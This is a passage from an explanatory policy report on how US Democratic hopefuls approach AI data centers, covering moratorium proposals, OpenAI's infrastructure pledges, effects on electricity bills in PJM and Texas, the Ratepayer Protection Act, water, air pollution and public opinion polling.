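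Pro-growth Democrats, some of whom use the label "abundance," think shortages of housing and energy raise the cost of living and that government should make both easier to build. By that logic, data centers' demand for power is a reason to add supply. Andrews's argument for the Saline Township campus fits that view, as did Shapiro's recruiting of data centers in 2025, before he put conditions on them.

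### Emanuel's plan to build more power

Emanuel has come closest to turning the pro-growth view into a national position. He told Axios in August that the call for a pause was "talking around a problem instead of trying to solve it." He proposed permitting reform to speed up project approvals and wanted large technology companies to pay for energy infrastructure upgrades.

Each half of the plan depends on the other. A company can agree to pay for a transmission line, but it cannot use the line until someone approves the route and builds the line. Until then, the data center has to wait or compete with other customers for existing power. Shapiro's conditions have the same weakness, since developers that must bring new power may be unable to get it for years. Emanuel's faster permits would help developers meet those conditions, which could otherwise halt projects unintentionally.

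However, people also live near power plants and transmission lines. Agencies can sometimes save time by hiring more staff, but reform often means giving opponents fewer chances to delay a project or letting a higher level of government overrule a lower one. Emanuel did not specify in his answer to Axios which approach he had in mind. If he wants to limit opponents' power to delay or block projects, he will be asking rural communities to accept power lines on terms that Khanna would forbid for data centers.

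Emanuel did say "a pause is fine," so it would be wrong to count him as a firm opponent of one.

### What the industry offered after the midterms

Responding to the November elections, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that moratoriums would have "real world consequences." He said communities could miss out on tax revenue and payments from companies, and that data centers were encouraging investment in American manufacturing.

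OpenAI made its offer on November 5, two days after the vote, in OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, lists what the company promised:

- It will pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, a pledge it first made in January.
- It will provide financial guarantees to protect other customers if it delays or cancels a project.
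- It will cut its power use when demand on the grid is especially high.
- It will stop using nondisclosure agreements, except to protect security information, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information."
- It will publish construction plans, noise projections and expected job numbers before work begins, then provide annual updates.

The guarantees and the cuts at peak times are the most useful parts. Like Newsom's rate laws, the guarantees address the risk that a utility builds for demand that never arrives. The cuts matter because utilities size their systems for the hours of highest demand. If a 1,400 MW campus could reduce its use by a quarter in those hours, the grid would need 350 MW less capacity to serve it.

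The secrecy promise is weaker than it sounds, because a company could call its power price or water use competitively sensitive. None of the commitments Deutscher lists would let a town refuse a project. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'*, quotes a brand strategist on OpenAI's preferred new name for data centers: "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse."

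The commitments cover future American campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). They therefore seem to leave out Saline Township, where construction is under way and Related Digital is the developer. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* had described separate protections for DTE's customers. A company that rents much of its computing can promise a lot about the data centers it owns without affecting most of the ones it uses.

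This makes OpenAI's request for legislation more important than its own pledge. It asked lawmakers to require all developers to cover their electricity costs and to limit nondisclosure agreements. A law would apply regardless of who owned the building. It would also stop competitors from saving money by not making the same pledge, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to want it. *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had worked on the compact for months and was already making these commitments at its sites, so the vote may have affected the compact's timing more than its content.

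### Regulating AI models instead of buildings

Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, wants the federal government to regulate AI roughly as it regulates nuclear energy or aviation. He said so on NBC's "Meet the Press" in September 2026, the Sunday after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Beeton reported. Asked about the danger, he said "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity. Axios reported that in February he had called for "a new social contract" in response to AI, which suggests he is concerned about jobs as well as disasters.

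His two examples, nuclear power and aviation, are regulated differently. A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and another approval to run it, and the commission can shut the reactor down. An AI agency with similar powers might license data centers. In aviation, a manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new aircraft design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. A similar rule for AI would require testing and certifying each powerful model, wherever its servers were.

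Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, also responded to Coxon. He said AI companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first" and that a regulatory system could easily solve the problem while letting research continue. His claim that this would be easy is hard to defend, because regulators would need tests that reliably detect a dangerous model, and a model could do harm during training, before anyone applied to release it.

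Murphy is also skeptical of the argument for racing China. In the essay his office sent Axios in August, he wrote that on a trip to Silicon Valley he found few "American values" guiding AI development. If he is right, it matters less than Whitmer and Shapiro assumed whether an American company wins the race.

Khanna went further than either of them on regulating AI models. He called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model, and protections for whistleblowers. He also supports pausing data center construction in three states, which shows that a hopeful can favor regulating both the buildings and the models.

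A Democrat can fear AI and still have good reasons to oppose a halt on data center construction. The danger comes mainly from what a model can do and how people use it. The same servers could screen medical scans or help someone plan a cyberattack, and a halt would restrict both uses equally. It would also leave existing data centers running, so a company could keep training a risky model in one of them. A licensing agency could stop that model while allowing the medical one. A presidential hopeful who takes this view also avoids having to defend canceled projects to the building trades unions.

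Licensing is difficult because it depends on an agency that does not exist yet. An inspector can see whether a company is building a data center, but judging whether a model is safe takes expertise that is mostly inside the companies. Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders also want federal review of AI products, and they differ from supporters of licensing mainly over whether construction should stop until Congress acts.

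### Silence is not opposition

Of these hopefuls, Whitmer has most clearly opposed a moratorium, saying she would not sign one. Buttigieg did not answer Axios' questions in August, and Murphy's office answered with his essay. Both support regulating AI, but that does not show that they oppose a construction pause.

Kamala Harris did not answer either. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of her 2024 campaign, had told Axios in February that data centers were a serious manifestation of public anxiety about AI and that it was "smart for Democrats to be on the front foot." He was giving his own opinion, which is weak evidence of hers. Elissa Slotkin, a senator from Michigan whom Beeton pictures among the hopefuls, does not appear in Axios' August article, and it is unclear whether Axios asked her. This is not enough evidence to list either woman as a supporter or opponent of a pause.

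Adam Carlson, the pollster who worried that Vance might endorse a moratorium first, called it "a big strategic error" for Democrats not to own the issue. He said any Democrat who followed Vance would look slow. Carlson is right that being early can make a position more believable, and the hopefuls who waited for the midterms now have the results. But Vance is unlikely to go first, because he would have to break with an administration that has promoted data centers from the start. Carlson's advice is also about winning elections, so it gives a hopeful who believes a pause would be bad policy a reason to explain that view but not to change it.

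Keeping quiet also has short-term appeal. Many unions and businesses that support data centers also endorse candidates and donate to campaigns, as Planet Detroit noted, while most voters oppose having a data center nearby. Whitmer took a clear position and angered members of her own party. A hopeful with no data center to approve could reasonably decide to wait, though a presidential primary will make that harder.

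## What data centers do to electricity bills and host communities

Ocasio-Cortez says data centers raise electricity bills, while some of Whitmer's allies in Michigan expect a large new customer to help keep them down. Both can be right in different places. Nationally, data centers probably lowered electricity rates a little through 2024. Since 2025 they have added billions of dollars to costs in PJM, a grid region covering all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, because companies there have not built power plants fast enough to meet demand. Towns that host data centers face separate questions about jobs, taxes, water and exhaust.

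### How a new data center changes other people's bills

A data center affects other customers' bills in four ways:

- It raises the wholesale price of power. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, so extra demand brings in more expensive ones. In most markets every plant then earns the higher price.
- It raises the price in the capacity market, which pays plants to be available at peak times.
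- It may need new lines, substations and power plants. The utility recovers what it spends on them from customers over decades.
- It helps pay for what the utility already owns. The old poles, wires and plants cost about the same however much power flows through them, so higher sales mean a smaller charge on each kilowatt-hour.

The first three raise bills and the fourth lowers them. An invented example shows how they can balance. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a new data center campus then buys 2 billion more.

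| | Total cost | Sales | Average cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campus | $1.0 billion | 10 billion kWh | 10 cents |
| Campus adds $100 million in cost | $1.1 billion | 12 billion kWh | 9.2 cents |
| Campus adds $400 million in cost | $1.4 billion | 12 billion kWh | 11.7 cents |

The break-even point is $200 million, because each new kilowatt-hour then costs 10 cents, the same as the old ones.

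Household bills also depend on how regulators divide the total cost. If the campus in the $400 million case paid the full amount, everyone else would still pay 10 cents. If it negotiated a rate of 5 cents, it would pay $100 million and other customers would pay 13 cents.

Making a campus pay its own costs does not always protect other customers, because the campus's demand can also raise the price of the power they already buy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region needs 100,000 MW of capacity and pays $100 per megawatt per day, or $3.65 billion a year. Data centers add 5,000 MW of demand, and the price doubles. The data centers pay $365 million a year, the full price of their own capacity. The other customers now pay $7.3 billion for the same 100,000 MW, and the extra money goes to the owners of power plants. Requiring data centers to pay for new power lines would not recover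 any of that money.

### How much power data centers will use

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers used 192 billion kWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and projects that they will use 649 billion kWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent. The researchers started from the servers and AI chips that companies plan to buy, estimated how much power each uses, and added the power used by cooling and other equipment.

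Much of the uncertainty in Smith and colleagues' 2030 range, 9.5 to 15.3 percent, is about how heavily companies will use the servers that answer users' questions. If those servers are busy 30 percent of the time instead of 20, and also draw more power when idle, the total rises to 782 billion kWh. Smith and colleagues did not model new regulation or a shortage of grid power, so their figures would be too high if either held back construction.

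Data centers account for about a third of the expected growth in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Utilities would therefore still have a lot to build even if Congress stopped new data centers tomorrow.

Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in some states than the national average. *Powering Intelligence*, an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) report by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that they will use 39 to 57 percent of Virginia's electricity by 2030. In the report's medium scenario, they use more than 20 percent of the electricity in each of eight states. EPRI gets much of its funding from utilities.

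### Studies that found no increase, or a fall

The best evidence that data centers have lowered rates also comes from EPRI. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) predicts where data centers go from the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan drew in each state, a measure chosen because it should not itself affect electricity prices. Directly comparing states with many data centers to states with few could mislead, since developers look for places where they expect power to stay cheap.

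By this method, a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, the average household lived in a state where capacity grew 160 percent, which by the same estimate cut its rates by 6 percent.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data centers, although a test designed for that problem still ruled out a price increase. More seriously, states with long highways may have had slower price growth for some other reason, such as cheap wind power, and the method would then wrongly attribute that slower growth to data centers.

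Watten and colleagues also checked whether businesses had shifted costs onto households. In states where commercial and industrial demand grew, households tended to pay slightly less for the same amount of power. This is a correlation, but widespread cost shifting would produce the opposite pattern.

Two other reviews reached similar conclusions about the country as a whole. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) associates growing demand with lower prices, because utilities use their existing equipment more fully. DeCourcey and Saraswat, writing for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates. The association has an interest in that finding because utilities profit from new demand. But both reviews make an exception for PJM, which is more persuasive coming from the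 utilities' own trade association.

Electricity has become more expensive in many places for reasons unrelated to data centers. The latest edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) covers prices through 2025. Utility Dive (2026) reported that average retail prices were only 3 percent higher than in 2019 after inflation, but that most of the increase came in 2025. Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates rose 33 percent from 2019 and industrial rates rose 27 percent.

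Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) point to storm and wildfire costs, aging grids and natural gas prices, as well as growing demand, as reasons for rising electricity prices. Google's charitable arm helped fund their Columbia University review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Between 2019 and 2025, residential prices rose faster than inflation in California, Maine and Maryland but more slowly than inflation in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. Iowa and Nevada both have large data centers, so it is hard to argue that data centers always make power expensive.

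Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the first of PJM's expensive capacity auctions began to affect costs in June 2025, so their study could not have picked up the increase that voters in New Jersey and Pennsylvania were complaining about in 2026. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse their result.

### The cost of capacity in PJM

PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, using a forecast of peak demand. Its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the costs in the last four main auctions to data centers. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the most recent auction.

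Most of this money is for data centers that companies have not yet built. In the first three of those auctions, data centers added $23.1 billion in costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). Utility Dive reported that $21.3 billion of that came from forecast growth beyond the existing data centers. Speculative proposals can raise bills if they get into the forecast, because other customers still pay for the capacity PJM bought even if the developer later cancels the project.

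Data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to capacity costs through July 2026, or 9 percent of PJM's wholesale price, according to Utility Dive (2026). A home using 10,500 kWh a year would pay about $110 more a year, or $9 a month, if its utility passed on the full amount. The figure excludes any effect on the price of energy or transmission.

Data centers explain only part of the rise in PJM's prices. The total wholesale price rose by $37 per megawatt-hour over the same months of 2025, so the capacity effect would explain less than a third of the rise even if all of it were new. The monitor's method also attributes the shortage to demand. Someone who thinks government should make it easier to build could say that the region had too few power plants, and that enough new ones would have kept prices down even with the data centers. Both explanations are consistent with the size of the shortage.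 Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM was about 210 MW short of its reserve target for the year beginning June 2026 and 6,520 MW short for the following year.

High prices are meant to solve this problem by giving companies a reason to build power plants. That may eventually work, but a plant takes years to build, and a data center can open sooner. Until new plants are running, households pay more and the owners of existing plants earn more for the same electricity.

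PJM also covers all or part of the states that Shapiro, Pritzker, Moore, Sherrill and Beshear govern. The monitor's figures make these governors' shift toward setting conditions on data centers look better founded. Ocasio-Cortez's claim about bills is also well supported within PJM, though she applies it to the whole country.

### What the Texas model adds

Texas has no capacity market like PJM's. Plants there earn most of their money by selling energy, and prices can rise steeply when supply is short. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in the state were finished by 2030. The projects would need 38.9 gigawatts.

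In the researchers' main case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh from May through October. A home using 1,200 kWh a month would pay about $20 more each month. Higher wholesale prices cause 68 percent of the increase, and charges for new transmission cause the other 32 percent.

Some hopefuls want developers to pay for grid upgrades, but in this model that would cover only the smaller part of what households lose.

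| Change to the Texas model | Increase in residential cost per kWh |
|---|---|
| Main case, with new gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.64 cents |
| Same case under the weather of 2019 to 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 cents |
| Companies can also build gas plants beside data centers | 0.92 cents |
| Data centers pay no share of transmission costs | 1.87 cents |

Texas divides transmission costs among customers by how much power they use at the summer peak, so a data center that cuts its use in those hours can reduce its share. If OpenAI cuts its demand at peak times, as it has promised, that would help the grid, but it could also leave Texas households with more of the transmission bill.

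Companies will probably not build all 371 projects, and some of the capacity in the model is already operating. But with only a quarter of the announced load, wholesale prices would still add 0.67 cents, about 60 percent of the 1.12 cents they would add with all of it.

Location also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested adding 5,000 MW at several places without building anything else. Near Houston, the grid fell short by 34.5 million kWh over the season. At Childress, where transmission is weak, it fell short by 18.7 billion kWh, more than 500 times as much. Building new lines along with new generation solved the problem at every location they tested.

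These results help explain why the studies disagree. A data center lowers rates if regulators make it pay its share and the utility either has spare capacity or can add more at less than its average cost. It raises rates where power plants are scarce, where the lines to the data center are full, or where one high price applies to everyone's power. Large parts of the country met the conditions for lower rates until 2024, but PJM no longer does.

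The Saline Township campus, for example, is outside the part of Michigan that belongs to PJM. Joey Andrews's argument that the campus could keep other customers' rates down is therefore plausible, but it depends on whether DTE can serve the campus for less than its current average cost.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In June 2026, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, which addresses data centers' effect on electricity bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52–0, and the House passed it 417–3 in September, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

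On September 30, senators voted 57–43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. Every Republican voted yes, along with four Democrats: Raphael Warnock, Jon Ossoff, Maggie Hassan and Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Booker, Kelly, Murphy and Van Hollen therefore voted no.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) sets out a standard for customers that need at least 100 MW at one site. A utility would charge such a customer the full added cost of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade the customer needs, even if it later cancels its contract. The text introduced in June would also require the customer to provide a financial guarantee before the utility builds anything. Davidson's *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (2026) reports that a committee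 substitute in July narrowed the bill to data centers.

But the bill itself would not make technology companies pay for anything, because it would only require states to consider the standard. States would have a year to begin and two years to decide, and they could reject it. Under the June text, a state that had already held a proceeding on a similar rule would not have to hold another.

Schumer called it "toothless" and said Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law." They proposed a mandatory alternative, the GRID Savings Act, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. John Thune, the Republican leader, said Democrats just wanted to deny his party a win before the election.

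Both had a point. The bill was weak, but Democrats would have given up nothing in policy by passing it, since it would not have stopped any state from doing more. Booker and Van Hollen are in a particularly hard position because their own Power for the People Act also asks states only to "consider" a separate rate for data centers. Their bill does have binding rules on connecting to the grid, which the Ratepayer Protection Act lacks.

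Passing the Ratepayer Protection Act might not have changed much. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" rules that states were already adopting (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). Rep. Kathy Castor gave the example of Virginia, which requires data centers to cover 85 percent of the cost of new transmission and distribution capacity (Office of Rep. Kathy Castor, *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, 2026).

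The bill also wouldn't stop a data center from raising the price of everyone else's power, which the Texas model shows could happen even if the data center paid for every upgrade it needed.

### Which proposals would protect bills

| Proposal | Cost of new lines and plants | Higher wholesale and capacity prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | States consider making data centers pay | No protection |
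| Newsom's laws | Data centers pay for connections and upgrades | Some protection, through charges for new generation |
| Shapiro's GRID standards | Developers pay | Protection if the new power is ready when the campus opens |
| Van Hollen and Booker's bill | Data centers pay for local transmission upgrades | Priority for those that bring enough clean power; grid operators can refuse others |
| Pritzker's halt to tax breaks | No protection | No protection |
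| Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium | No new costs from AI data centers during the halt | No further rise from new AI data centers during the halt |

The rules that require new power do more for households than those that only divide up the cost of the grid. Bowring would go further and have data centers sign contracts for their own generation. PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that cannot. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from the cost of data centers' energy and infrastructure. Bowring said they could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because their demand raises prices in an auction that everyone shares.

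A separate auction would also solve the forecasting problem, because a developer that had to commit to 15 years of capacity would have a strong reason not to request power it might never use. Shapiro's order supports something similar, but PJM and federal regulators have to approve the rules.

A moratorium would probably also help in PJM, because much of the cost there is for data centers that do not exist yet. Removing them from the forecast would reduce the capacity PJM has to buy. Relief would be slow, though, because auctions have already set prices through at least May 2028. Elsewhere, a halt could keep out data centers that would have lowered other customers' rates, so on bills alone, the case for a national halt is weaker than the case for one in PJM.

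None of these proposals would do much about the cost of equipment. Rhodium Group says proposed data centers are contributing to a shortage of important grid equipment, so a utility far from any data center may pay more to replace its own. A billing rule wouldn't ease the shortage, but more factories making the equipment or fewer data centers would help.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Most of a data center's jobs end with construction. A rural town may still welcome the permanent ones, such as the 450 that would remain at Saline Township, especially if they pay well. But the number in a press release does not show how many local people will be better off, because some construction workers will travel from elsewhere and some permanent jobs may go to people who already had good ones nearby. To measure the local benefit, a study would have to compare places that got data centers with similar places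 that did not.

Tax revenue is usually the stronger local argument for a data center. A campus puts billions of dollars of taxable property in a small area and adds no students to the local schools. The annual tax revenue Oracle projects for Saline Township equals about 1 percent of the cost of the campus.

Texas may also be losing money, because it exempts qualifying data centers from its sales tax. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies and criticizes many of them, puts the cost of the exemption at close to $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). That is about $300 per Texas household and, at the state's 6.25 percent rate, implies about $53 billion in tax-free purchases of equipment and other goods. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there in November, wants to end the exemption.

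A state can give up about as much in sales tax on a data center as local governments collect in property tax. In a hypothetical example, a company buys $1 billion of servers, and the state gives up $62.5 million in sales tax. The county and its school district tax property at 2 percent, and the servers lose a fifth of their original value each year, so the local governments collect $60 million over five years.

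As in Illinois, the real cost of the exemption depends on what the company would have done without it, which companies know but governors mostly have to guess. If the company would have built in Texas anyway, the state gave up $62.5 million for nothing. If it would have gone to Oklahoma, the state lost nothing and the county gained $60 million.

Residents of the host county get the property tax, while taxpayers in every other county share the cost of the exemption. Matthew Rodriguez, who runs an organizing group in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans heard there was no money for schools while the state was "giving billions to data centers." The host county gets less than the example suggests if it has granted its own tax break to win the project.

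Pritzker's halt addresses the state's loss. Khanna's repayment rule would partly protect a state after it has made a deal. Neither would create more permanent jobs, and it is hard to see what would, because a data center needs few people to run it.

### Water

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which does not return to the local supply. The amounts are small nationally. U.S. public water systems supply close to 40 billion gallons a day, and 100 campuses like Archbald's Wildcat Ridge, at 3.3 million gallons a day each, would use less than 1 percent of that.

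For Archbald, however, 3.3 million gallons is a lot. The borough's 7,500 residents use around 600,000 gallons a day at home, at about 80 gallons each, and the campus would have needed more than five times as much. A large river or reservoir could supply that, but a few municipal wells probably could not. Evaporative cooling also uses the most water in hot weather, when supplies are often lowest and other customers are using more too.

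Some people say that data centers use little water and others say that one could drain their town, often because the first group is looking at national use and the second at local supply. The national total does little to help a council decide on a single campus. The council needs to know how much water the campus will use on the hottest day of a dry year, where that water will come from, and who else depends on the source.

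California's new disclosure law should give councils much of this information, and the written finding on supply that Khanna wants would give them more. Either would work better with a limit that the operator had to obey after the data center opened. Shapiro's standards do restrict water use, but only for developers that agree to them.

Companies can also avoid most on-site water use by cooling with air or by circulating the same water in a closed loop. These systems often use more electricity, so a strict water rule in Pennsylvania could add a little to bills across PJM, where power is short. Many of the power plants that supply data centers also evaporate water. A campus's on-site figures don't include that water, which may come from a river counties away.

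### Air pollution

Most data centers that take all their power from the grid produce little exhaust from day to day. The pollution comes from the power plants that supply them, and increasingly those plants may be on the same site. A study by the research firm Cleanview, described in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, found that about a third of planned data centers would have their own power, mostly from gas.

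An efficient gas plant powering a 1,000 MW data center campus at full load all year would emit about 3.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as 750,000 cars emit in a year. The climate effect is the same wherever the plant is. Gas plants also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. They most affect people who live downwind.

This puts two popular demands in conflict. The governors want data centers to bring their own power so that bills do not rise. In the Texas model, letting companies build gas plants beside their data centers cut the increase in residential costs across the state from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh, saving about $9 a month for a home that uses 1,200 kWh. But the model placed new gas plants at 44 of the 51 sites where the data centers connect to the grid, so most of these sites' neighbors would also live near a power plant.

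Van Hollen and Booker's bill avoids the conflict by giving priority to data centers that bring low- or zero-carbon power. That approach would be slower and perhaps more expensive, because data centers run through the night, when solar panels produce no power. Shapiro's standards would let a data center campus get most of its power from on-site gas turbines.

Diesel generators are a smaller but very local problem. A large campus may have dozens for power failures. Operators test them for only a few hours a year, but their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine soot, and they may be close to homes.

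Backup diesel generators could run more often if grid operators start relying on data centers to cut their power use. A data center can do that by pausing some of its computing, using batteries, or switching to diesel. The emergency power cuts that Shapiro wants could therefore add diesel exhaust on hot days when smog is already bad. The Van Hollen-Booker bill's condition on backup power would discourage this. A state could also discourage it by limiting generators to tests and real power failures.

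Residents may find it harder to learn what a data center emits. Cohen writes that the Trump administration is trying to end public disclosure of data centers' air pollution. The quarterly federal reports in Ocasio-Cortez's bill would instead increase disclosure. Khanna's impact report would come before a community approved a project, so it could only predict the generators' emissions. Residents of a place like Archbald would also need measurements after the campus opened, which states can require in their own permits whatever the administration decides.

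## Does opposition cross party lines and the rural-urban divide?

Most Democrats and most Republicans oppose an AI data center near their homes, and people in cities are about as likely to object as people in rural areas. On that question, Cohen is right that the issue unites voters who usually disagree. The parties differ more on whether the country should build AI data centers at all, and it is less clear that opponents want the same policy.

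### Democrats and Republicans

Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone from March 2 to 18 whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Seventy-one percent were opposed, 48 percent strongly, with a margin of error of four points. In the same survey, only 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Fox News reported similar results in July. *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters opposed data centers in their area by 40 points, which would be about 70 percent to 30 if nearly everyone chose a side.

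Other polls from the summer vary widely. Heatmap Pro surveyed 2,045 registered voters in August and found 75 percent opposed to a data center near their community, TechRadar (2026) reported. But a survey of 2,007 adults that month for ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers, found only 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in favor, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

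Much of the difference probably comes from how pollsters treat people without a firm view. Only 3 percent of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, while 28 percent of ITIF's were neither for nor against. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July were opposed and 25 percent chose neither side.

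Strong opposition varies much less between polls. It was 48 percent in Gallup's poll, 44 percent in Annenberg's and 45 percent in a June survey of 3,200 adults described in the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. A little under half the country strongly opposes a data center nearby, and many of the rest could be persuaded either way.

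Democrats were more opposed to data centers than Republicans were in every poll that compared them. The earliest was a survey of 5,428 people that Climate Power (2026), a climate advocacy group, ran in late January and early February. The gap was largest in a July poll by Public First for Politico, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

| Poll in 2026 | What people opposed | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
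|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Power, January–February | AI data centers | 55% (Harris voters) | 48% (Trump voters) | 7 points |
| Gallup, March | One in their area | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | One in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Politico, July | One within 3 miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 points |

The gap appears to grow during the year, but the table alone cannot establish a trend because different pollsters asked different questions. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) provides better evidence from Politico's own polling, which found that Americans' views had become both more negative and more polarized in six months. If that continues, data centers could become an ordinary partisan issue by 2028.

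For now, data centers are still an unusual issue because opposition to them crosses party lines. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, called the backlash the fastest development in his 15 years of polling there and told Pluribus News that "data centers don't have a partisan friend." Democrats tend to worry more than Republicans about the environmental effects of industry, but *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports that in a September 2025 survey the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. A year later, EPIC and AP-NORC found that concern had grown, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

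Younger adults are only somewhat more likely than older ones to oppose data centers. Gallup found opposition at 74 percent among people aged 18 to 34 and 69 percent among those 55 and over. Annenberg found a larger gap, with 70 percent of adults under 30 opposed and 57 percent of those 65 and older. Young men may be an exception. In April they viewed data centers favorably by 15 points, while seniors viewed them unfavorably by 5, according to Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for Climate Power.

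### City and country

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found no meaningful difference in total opposition between urban and rural residents. A poll of 1,000 people includes only about 200 from rural areas, so it could miss a gap of several points. Opposition did vary by region, at 76 percent in the Midwest, 75 percent in the South, 68 percent in the East and 63 percent in the West.

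Three-quarters of planned data centers are also in the Midwest and the South, according to *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Seets and Radde (2026). As of February, 87 percent of operating data centers were in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones were in rural areas. Thirty-nine percent of planned data centers were in counties that had none.

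If companies built everything on that list, the number of rural data centers would rise from about 400 to more than 1,400, and their share of the national total would rise from 13 percent to about 31 percent. About a fifth of Americans live in rural areas. These figures use the Census Bureau's definition of rural, which is anywhere outside a town or city of roughly 5,000 or more people, so some of these sites are on the edges of large metropolitan areas.

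Rural residents would therefore live with much more of the noise, construction and lost farmland, though their counties would also collect most of the property tax. Higher electricity prices can affect customers across a whole grid region such as PJM, which gives urban and rural voters a shared reason to object.

However, the planned sites would put few additional Americans near a data center. Seets and Radde found that 38 percent already live within 5 miles of one, and the planned sites would raise that to 42 percent. Many people who live near one don't know it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 23 percent think there might be a data center near their home, including 8 percent who are sure.

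Living near a data center also seems to have little effect on opinion. In Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults, people near an existing or planned data center had about the same views of its effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs as everyone else. Local governments often restrict data centers before a developer proposes a project. According to Miklian's *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), they had adopted restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, and 256 of those counties had no recorded data center project.

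A local fight over a data center may affect opinion more than the data center itself. Global Strategy Group interviewed 272 voters in rural counties where residents or officials had contested a data center. These voters viewed data centers unfavorably by 46 percent to 34, while voters nationally were slightly favorable. Urban and suburban voters in contested counties were close to the national average. The fights may have changed rural voters' minds, or they may have started in places where people already disliked data centers. In either case, the strongest opponents in April included people in rural counties that Democrats often lose, which gives some support to Cohen's argument.

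### Nearby, anywhere, or a national halt

Cohen writes that 71 percent of Americans oppose building data centers, but Gallup asked only about building one in the respondent's area. A person can oppose a data center nearby and still want the country to have more of them.

In a Global Strategy Group survey from April 9 to 19, registered voters supported building data centers in the United States by 43 percent to 34 percent but opposed building them in their own community by 44 percent to 35 percent. The survey included 1,003 registered voters nationwide, plus extra interviews with some groups.

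By the fall, opposition to data centers anywhere in the country was higher. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), an ABC News poll published a week after Cohen's article, found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new construction in the United States and even more opposed it in their own communities. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because nearly everyone in the ABC poll took a side on a related question about AI. But opposition had probably grown too. Annenberg found that opposition to data centers in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July.

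On building nationally, the parties disagree more than they do about their own neighborhoods. ITIF's August poll asked about building more data centers in America to train AI models:

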